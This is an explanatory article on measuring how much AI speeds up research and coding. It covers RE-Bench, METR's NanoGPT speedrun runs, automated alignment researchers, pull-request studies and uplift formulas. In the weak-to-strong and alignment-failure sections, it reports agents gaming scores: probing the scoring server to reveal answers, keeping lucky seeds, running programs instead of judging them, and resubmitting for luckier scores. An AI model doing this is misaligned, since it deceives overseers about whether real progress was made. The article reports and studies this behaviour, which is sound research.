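Improvements to a program's speed multiply, so it makes more sense to compare the newer model with the person by counting doublings than by dividing 52 by 4, which gives 13. The person's 4x speedup is two doublings and the model's 52x speedup is 5.7, or 2.9 times as many. If every doubling took a person the same two to four hours, reaching 52x would take 11 to 23 hours. The real figure is probably higher because programmers usually find the easiest improvements first, but one human result isn't enough to estimate how much higher.

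The result also depends on how much the starting code can still be improved. Agents achieve far smaller gains on code that people have spent years optimising, as METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun shows.

### Curves that cross

An AI agent working alone usually has a quality-time curve with a different shape from a person's, so which of them does better can depend on the time allowed. For example, if a person reaches a quality of $10\,t^{0.5}$ after $t$ hours and an agent reaches $20\,t^{0.25}$, the agent's work is better before 16 hours and the person's is better after that.

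| Hours allowed | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 16 | 40 | 40 |
| 256 | 160 | 80 |

A one-hour test would show that the agent is twice as good as the person, and a 256-hour test would show the opposite.

The best-known real example is RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks that Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024. They compared AI agents with 61 human experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

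According to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with a METR researcher, people accomplish little in the first two hours because they are still getting oriented, but then keep improving. The agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops. The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is therefore partly due to how little the experts had done by then, since dividing by a score close to zero can make almost any lead look large.

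METR (2026) explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and then slows down, while a person can keep going higher. Running the agent twice doesn't double the gain because the second run finds mostly the same apples.

The agents tested in RE-Bench are long out of date. In July 2026, METR still thought that agents generally did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, but newer agents keep improving for longer. On the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stopped improving early, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were still improving after thousands of dollars of spending. If agents eventually do better than people at every budget, their performance curves will no longer cross.

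### The NanoGPT speedrun at a fixed budget

METR's cost comparison gives each agent an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

To estimate what people achieve, METR interviewed two of the most productive speedrun contributors about six of their improvements. These took an average of 24 hours each and reduced training time by 9.8 per cent in total, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind every contribution from the code and discussion, then raised these estimates because they were too low for the six improvements from the interviews. Its final estimate was 16 hours per 1 per cent reduction, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This excludes time spent thinking about and discussing ideas, the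 earlier research that contributors drew on, and computing costs, which were only a few hundred dollars per improvement.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a March 2026 version of the code, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. The agents had 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. At METR's rate, a person with $10,000 would reduce the training time by about 4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced it by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. The expenditure horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

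| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The size of the improvement at the crossing point is more stable. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of a 1 per cent improvement gives 1.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 in the middle row and 1.4 per cent in the bottom row, and 0.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 in both. The improvement is much smaller in the top row because a person who can find 1 per cent for $1,000 overtakes the agents almost immediately.

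The horizon also overstates how much money an agent saves, because the agent stops being worth paying before it reaches the horizon. Suppose a person achieves 1 per cent for every $2,500 spent, and an agent given $x$ dollars achieves $0.02\sqrt{x}$ per cent. The horizon is then $2,500, at which both achieve 1 per cent. But after $625, the agent's next dollar buys less than a dollar of human work would. By then the agent has achieved 0.5 per cent, which would have cost $1,250 in human work, so it saves $625, a quarter of the horizon.

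Training times vary from run to run, so an agent can mistake luck for progress. METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Some of the remaining improvements were real but useless outside the contest. For example, GPT-5.5 saved time by no longer updating part of the model just before it reached the target score, which only works for that exact target. The speedrun's maintainer, who called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", would have rejected this one. By the maintainer's estimate, about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's improvement and about half of GPT-5.5's were worth accepting, which leaves improvements of roughly 0.9 and 0.5 per cent.

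These runs probably understate what the latest agents can do. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The starting code also included improvements found by AI, which left fewer for the agents to find. However, METR doesn't know whether the companies had trained their models on this contest. If they had, the results would overstate how well the agents handle new problems. The runs also don't measure how much agents help people who work with them. METR expects a person who uses an agent well to do better than either alone, but its 2025 trial with software developers showed that this doesn't always happen.

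### Clock time, experiments and tokens

The result of a fixed-budget comparison also depends on what the budget counts. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups research ideas, chooses which to try, and tests several at once. It was tested against other automated research systems on ten engineering tasks, so the results don't show how research with AI compares with research without it. All the systems used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five tasks they had up to six hours and 300 experiments, and on the other five they had 12 or 24 hours and 60 experiments.

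AIM scored an average of 67.0 per cent on the six-hour tasks, while the next best system scored 65.4. On the longer tasks it scored 55.8 per cent, and the next best score was 50.9. On a six-hour task to speed up a calculation that language models use, AIM reached 90.5 per cent after 3.3 hours. Its closest competitor peaked at 86.2 per cent after 3.5 hours, and AIM passed that score about 3.1 times faster. This experiment therefore gives a fixed-quality speedup of 3.1 but a fixed-time quality ratio of only 1.05. If both curves followed the power law from earlier, $b$ would be about 0.04, so additional time would hardly improve the score.

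Because AIM tests ideas in parallel, it can save hours without running fewer experiments. This is worthwhile if experiments are cheap and a deadline is close, but not if each experiment occupies expensive computers.

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the number of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. On twelve AI research tasks, its system scored 10.3 per cent higher on average than a simpler one called AutoResearch and made about half as many attempts. The token budget doesn't count time or computer use, so it isn't possible to tell whether this system or AIM is more efficient.

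As it runs, AIM also uses a separate step to discard results that solve the wrong task or exploit the scoring, though the experiments behind them still count towards the budget. When Choi and colleagues removed this step, the score on the task where AIM had reached 90.5 per cent fell to 87.6. Discarding bad results stops the system from building on them.

### Automated researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

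Anthropic has run similar experiments on safety research. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong AI model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a score for this problem, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

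A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on this problem in parallel. The models being trained had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and after five days they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

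It isn't clear how many times better that is, because the agents' score is 4.2 times as high but the part of the gap they left open is 26 times smaller (0.03 instead of 0.77).

The comparison also doesn't quite hold time fixed. The agents took fewer days than the researchers but worked a combined 800 hours, compared with about 112 for the two researchers if they worked eight hours a day. The researchers also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could try anything. The result shows that a team of agents can do much better than a week of careful tuning, but not how well two people would have done in a week of open-ended research.

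The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit answers to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some retrained a model with many different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. In a coding version of the task, where a model had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of this, and when they fixed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

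Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that the researchers disqualified the entries that cheated, then tested the agents' two best methods on new kinds of data. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it about doubled the score of the researchers' own methods. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas in the training of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they adapted the idea poorly, but the method may also work well only on models and data like those the agents had used.

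New data has to be different enough to expose a shortcut. On the maths and coding tasks, Wen and colleagues also tested methods on harder problems of the same type, and methods that relied on quirks in the data still did well because the harder problems had the same quirks.

### Automated researchers on ten alignment failures

A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deception, helping with harmful requests, and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each with about half an hour of training on one GPU, and could see each other's results.

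For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score of methods that do well on only some benchmarks. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40 per cent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

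They took other precautions against misleading scores. The agents never saw the test questions, and another AI model checked their code for banned shortcuts before each method ran. Methods that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified. Each of the ten behaviours also had another benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others.

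Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds open-ended conversations with another to see whether it misbehaves. They had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test this way, so the Petri results are a better check on those methods than the benchmark results. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

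To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to come up with an idea for one of seven behaviours, and submitted 30 ideas in total. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours.

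Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents could learn from the results of roughly 150 methods for each behaviour. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without making the model too much worse at other things, so the agents didn't have much to beat. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, with more time and resources to develop them.

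Picking the best of 150 results also inflates the agents' score. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only because of measurement noise, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value on average. With a standard deviation of two points, the top-scoring method would look about five points better than it is. The score of the best of four human ideas would be inflated by only about one standard deviation. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same time and access to scores, then test the best method from each on new benchmarks.

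In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to tell them where to start, at least on problems with a clear score and plenty of published research. It is unclear whether this also holds for safety work that is harder to score, because agents need a score to improve.

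Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and one of the 26 reached the top three for its behaviour. They excluded the cheating attempts, and none of the methods they reported involved cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on its score might do more to manipulate the tests.

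Their last experiment was closer to how an AI company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set raised the model's score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The score came from Petri tests of the ten behaviours. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that score, the model could still be much worse than the released version in ways those tests don't cover.

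## Volume of output and what it is worth

Output volume is the easiest speedup to measure because nobody has to judge quality. GitHub and similar platforms, where programmers store and share code, log the author, date and size of every change. A company can therefore count its whole staff's output every day and compare it with output from the years before anyone used AI. Nobody has to work without AI for this comparison, whereas getting people to agree to do so was the main obstacle in METR's second trial.

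A count of pull requests gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new training method, and a count of lines favours a long program over a short one that does the same job. Both leave out reading, meetings and planning experiments. People may also try to raise a count once their employer sets it as a target.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged about eight times as much code (added it to the shared codebase) per person per day as in 2024. The daily amount per person had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad the count, but AI can write longer code without anyone intending it. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

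Average output per person also depends on who counts as a contributor. Anthropic's chart includes everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average would fall if salespeople started coding and rise if occasional contributors stopped. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which summarises an Anthropic study, reports managers now make twice as many commits (saved changes to code) as before.

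According to the same article, by August 2026 the AI agents that individual employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Hours measure effort rather than output, and agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

Outsiders have little evidence of speedup other than output volume. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers.

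### Pull requests at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 2.09 times as many, 44.3, in April 2026.

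Because other things at the company also changed over those months, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and then kept growing, reaching twice the earlier level after about nine months. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Estimates of the average gain after adoption range from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the statistical method.

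The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target. They worked about one more day a month, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. Output changed little around the announcement, though developers chasing a target would probably have reacted at once. These checks make deliberate padding unlikely, but as He and colleagues point out, they don't show what the added code was worth.

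The evidence on quality is also limited. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. Both figures would probably look much worse if the additional code were mostly broken. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so pull requests became easier to merge. Developers also undo a change only if they notice a fault in it.

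Bug fixes also add to the count. At the April 2026 level of AI use, developers made 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no data on which bugs developers fixed. If some came from AI-written code, the count includes both the mistake and its correction as output. But they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

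Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Other companies would probably gain less, because this one put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, where AI helped most. Output in code repositories created since 2022 rose by 44 per cent after adoption, compared with 12 per cent in older ones.

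### From lines of code to released software

What a study counts can matter more than its statistical method. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations.

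| Count | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by only 30 per cent. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so Demirer and colleagues checked their method by applying it to coding tools without AI.

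They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If people still need as long to review and release code, writing more of it adds little to final output. The estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero means that one input can't replace the other at all and higher values mean that it can do so more easily.

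The number of releases may understate the gain, since a release with twice as many new features still counts as one. But Demirer and colleagues found no sign of a larger gain in usage. Across four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores, they found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The share of new apps that hardly anyone used also rose. Either the additional apps are poor or people need more time to discover them, and the data can't show which.

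Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI tools increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. For AI agents, the bottleneck was code review.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do, so a measure of its benefit depends on which tasks it covers. In its note on task choice, METR defines three measures:

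- Uplift on old tasks is the time that people's pre-AI tasks take without AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people do now that they have AI, including those that don't use it.
- Uplift in value is the factor by which the worth of a person's work rises once they can choose their tasks knowing AI is available.

METR's example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests gives 33 per cent for old tasks and 50 per cent for new ones. To calculate the uplift in value, METR assumes that a day's work is worth

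$$\text{value} = \sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$$

Under this formula, the engineer needs both documents and pull requests, and splitting the day evenly is the best choice with or without AI. Without AI, the engineer finishes four documents and four pull requests, worth 4. With AI, the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests, worth $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.66. The uplift in value is 41 per cent (5.66/4 = 1.41).

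The gaps grow when AI speeds up one kind of task much more than another. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes an hour. The engineer finishes 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

| | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
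| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the right-hand column, the work done in a day before AI would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, and the work done in a day with AI would take 24 hours without it instead of 8.

The uplift in value lies between the other two because the engineer chooses the best use of the day. When pull requests are twice as fast, the old day's work takes six hours with AI, so in eight hours the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of everything, which would be worth 1.33 times as much as before. The engineer chooses to do four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much. The uplift in value therefore can't be below the uplift on old tasks.

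The upper limit follows from the engineer's choice before AI. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two-thirds of it, worth 3.77. The engineer instead chose four documents and four pull requests, worth 4. The old day's work was therefore worth at least two-thirds of the new day's, so the uplift in value can't exceed 1.5, the uplift on new tasks.

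Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove this for any number of tasks. Let $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ be the hours that task $j$ takes without and with AI, let $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ be how many times a person does that task before and after AI, and let $u$ be the value of all the work. Then

$$\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \;\le\; \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

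The left side is the uplift on old tasks and the right side is the uplift on new tasks. Economists use the same result to measure the cost of living, where the measured effect of a price change depends on whether they price the goods people used to buy or the goods people buy now.

### When the ordering fails

The proof requires that people use their time in the best possible way and that doing twice as much of everything doubles the value of their work, and either condition can fail.

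Suppose AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer spends six hours a day on documents anyway because they enjoy writing them with AI. The engineer now finishes six documents and four pull requests a day. The uplift on old tasks is still 33 per cent, and the uplift on new tasks is 10/8, or 25 per cent. The uplift in value is $\sqrt{24}/4$, or 22 per cent, which is now smaller than both.

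People can also misjudge where AI helps. They choose tasks according to how much they think AI speeds them up, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged the speedup by around forty percentage points. METR adds that someone may spend time on an unproductive use of AI to learn. It also notes that the result depends on how researchers divide a day into tasks, which they have no standard method for doing.

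In research, doubling output probably doesn't double its value, because a second paper on the same question is usually worth less than the first. Suppose the value of the engineer's work is only the square root of what the earlier formula gives, so that four times as much of everything is worth twice as much. The old day is then worth 2 and the new one 2.38, an uplift in value of 19 per cent, which is below the 33 per cent for old tasks. Value can instead be measured by the time the engineer would have needed without AI to produce work worth as much as the new day's. That time is 11.3 hours instead of 8, which gives 41 per cent again. This measures how much time AI is worth to the engineer, but not how much the company gains from having more documents and pull requests.

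### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it has little value and takes so long without AI that hardly anyone does it, but is quick with AI. For example, Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. The apps took minutes instead of the months they would have taken without AI, but he had not thought them worth the effort before, even with earlier AI tools. They argue that it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had massively increased. They also suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers say they feel two to ten times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

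An example based on one from METR shows how much this can distort the uplift on new tasks. A researcher works 40 hours a week and spends four of them using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9.

The researcher would not have spent 120 hours on the website, so it is worth less than 120 hours of ordinary work. It is worth at least four, assuming the researcher spends time sensibly, so the uplift in value could be between 1 and 3.9. If the website is worth six hours of ordinary work, the uplift in value is 42/40, or 1.05. If the same website would have taken 1,200 hours by hand, the uplift on new tasks would be 30.9 and the uplift in value would still be 1.05. This is why Cunningham and Whitfill say that the uplift on new tasks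 can overstate value by any factor.

A task that nobody would have done without AI can still be useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were clearly worth something to the company, but probably less than four years of an engineer's time, since it had not assigned anyone to the job.

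Tasks can also change within a category, which makes the problem harder to spot. METR's example is an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17 per cent. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11 per cent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80 per cent, making them five times faster. Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation, gives a gain of about $0.11 \times \ln 5$, or 0.177.

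METR thinks this calculation gives too high an estimate, although one might expect a low one because it starts from the mix of work people did before AI. Its reason is that the fivefold speedup comes from the particular jobs that people gave Claude. A translator may give Claude the paragraphs it handles well and translate the rest as slowly as before. If people shift towards such jobs within each category, a huge speedup on the jobs researchers observe could come with only a tiny gain in value.

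### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code meant for researcher uplift, the factor by which one researcher's effective output rises with compute held fixed. Kwa assumes that research output $Y$ depends on the amount of code a researcher writes, $C$, and the amount of everything else, $E$, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

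$$Y = C^{\beta} E^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by $M$ and leaves everything else unchanged, the researcher uplift is

$$U = \frac{(MC)^{\beta} E^{1-\beta}}{C^{\beta} E^{1-\beta}} = M^{\beta}$$

With eight times the code and half of working time spent coding, this gives $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83. METR's engineer is the same case with $M = 2$, so the uplift in value was $2^{0.5}$, or 1.41.

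The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, of 1 between code and other work. Kwa tested other values and found that the answer barely changes. If $g$ is the factor by which AI increases the code written per hour, then for other values of $\sigma$

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + 1 - \beta\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting $M$ to 8 determines both $g$ and $U$.

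| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers move their time to the other work, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller increase in code per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly because $M$ happens to be near $e^2$, or 7.4, where the effect of $\sigma$ on the estimate is close to zero. The estimate would depend more on $\sigma$ if the increase in code were much larger or smaller.

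The formula's result depends far more on $\beta$, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people find reasonable when Kwa asks them. A share of 30 per cent gives 1.87, and 70 per cent gives 4.29. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers used their time.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort in software production, which may not apply to coding and other research work. If it did, Kwa's formulas would imply that AI had made coding about 270 times faster and that researchers spent under 2 per cent of their time on it. Kwa considers even 3.5 per cent, the share implied by an elasticity of 0.3, implausibly low, and concludes that the elasticity must be at least about 0.5. One could also conclude that much of the additional code isn't equivalent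 to the old code.

Kwa suggests that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and that a line of low-stakes code tends to be worth less. When Kwa assumed that the speedup on high-stakes code was the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, estimated researcher uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also write more lines for the same result. In METR's first trial, pull requests from ten developers had roughly 1.83 times as many added lines when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has also become 1.83 times as long for the same functions, an eightfold increase in lines is about a 4.4-fold increase in real code. The simple formula then gives 2.09, and the version with low-stakes and high-stakes code gives 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by more than a factor of about two. Code per person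 rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI already wrote most of the code and the newer models did not seem much wordier.

Some code may work but be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long-running agents and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Most of Kwa's colleagues get less than a 25-fold speedup on such code. If they spend their time sensibly, code that would take an hour to write by hand must therefore be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of ordinary coding, or they would do better to write ordinary code.

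However, staff may do more coding with AI than the research needs, because it can be fun. Kwa expects this problem to grow with the speedup from AI, whereas verbosity should stay closer to a constant factor.

All of these would lower the estimate, but Kwa's model also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to about 3.2. Kwa's best guess for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. The effect on a whole company's progress would be smaller because progress also depends on compute.

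Nate Rush of METR, who worked on its first trial, accepts that a researcher uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and around half of it has very little value, the increase in real code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that changes in who counts as a contributor don't matter. They agree that the corrections lower the estimate but differ on how much. Anthropic's internal data could help to settle this. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics, but no other person did.

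### Asking workers what AI is worth

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work 3 times faster. METR also asked about value in three ways: how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. Expressed as multiples, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2.

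The gap fits METR's explanation that people now do more low-value tasks that AI has made quick, though METR had expected an even larger gap. METR also intended its value questions about time and about fractions to produce matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

The survey results also call for caution because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. Seven respondents answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could find public work by only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, though they may have overcorrected.

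Anthropic's own poll in March 2026 produced a higher figure. The median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it comes close to measuring the uplift on old tasks. If the answers were accurate and the ordering held, the uplift in value would be at least 4. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their new tasks instead, which would make 4 an upper limit. Anthropic also expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

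### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Records of how people work with AI don't depend on memory. METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code. An AI model read summaries of the sessions and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, measured as the number of ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If someone was working with several agents at once, each period counted only once.

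The time-savings factor ranged from about 1.5 for one staff member to about 13 for another. The person with the highest figure averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. In METR's first trial, developers worked on one issue at a time, so the trial may have missed some of the gain from running agents in parallel. However, the additional tasks people do in parallel may be less valuable.

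METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, because transcripts contain only the work for which people chose to use AI. Suppose someone spends four hours coding, with AI speeding up the work by a factor of 4, and another four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 2.5, but an estimate based on the transcripts would be 4.

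Some of the tasks also wouldn't have happened without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, 3.5 fell into this category and accounted for about 47 per cent of the time the sample was estimated to take without AI. In an internal Anthropic survey, 27 per cent of the work that staff did with Claude was of this kind.

The estimates of time without AI are probably too high as well. In most of the 34 cases that METR checked against human estimates, the AI model's estimate was higher, and on average it was within a factor of two to three of the human one. The model's estimate is for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff specialise in their tasks and would do them faster. The model also tends to count a task as successful if the person left without complaining. When several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, their figures were all lower than those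 from the transcripts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, used AI models in a similar way on code from the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced code that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI also considers its estimates an upper bound, since engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

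### What low-quality output does to each measure

The engineer in METR's example completes pull requests twice as fast with AI. On an ordinary day, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests.

On another day, the engineer spends one of the eight hours using AI to build small tools that nobody needs. The tools would have taken 20 hours to build by hand, and they add ten pull requests to the count. In the remaining seven hours, the engineer produces 3.5 documents and seven useful pull requests.

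On a day with mistakes, two of the first six pull requests are faulty, and the engineer uses the last two to repair them. The count is still eight, but the engineer has finished only six changes to the software.

| | Ordinary day | Unneeded tools | Faults and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with four without AI | 2 times | 4.25 times | 2 times |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 33% | 20% |
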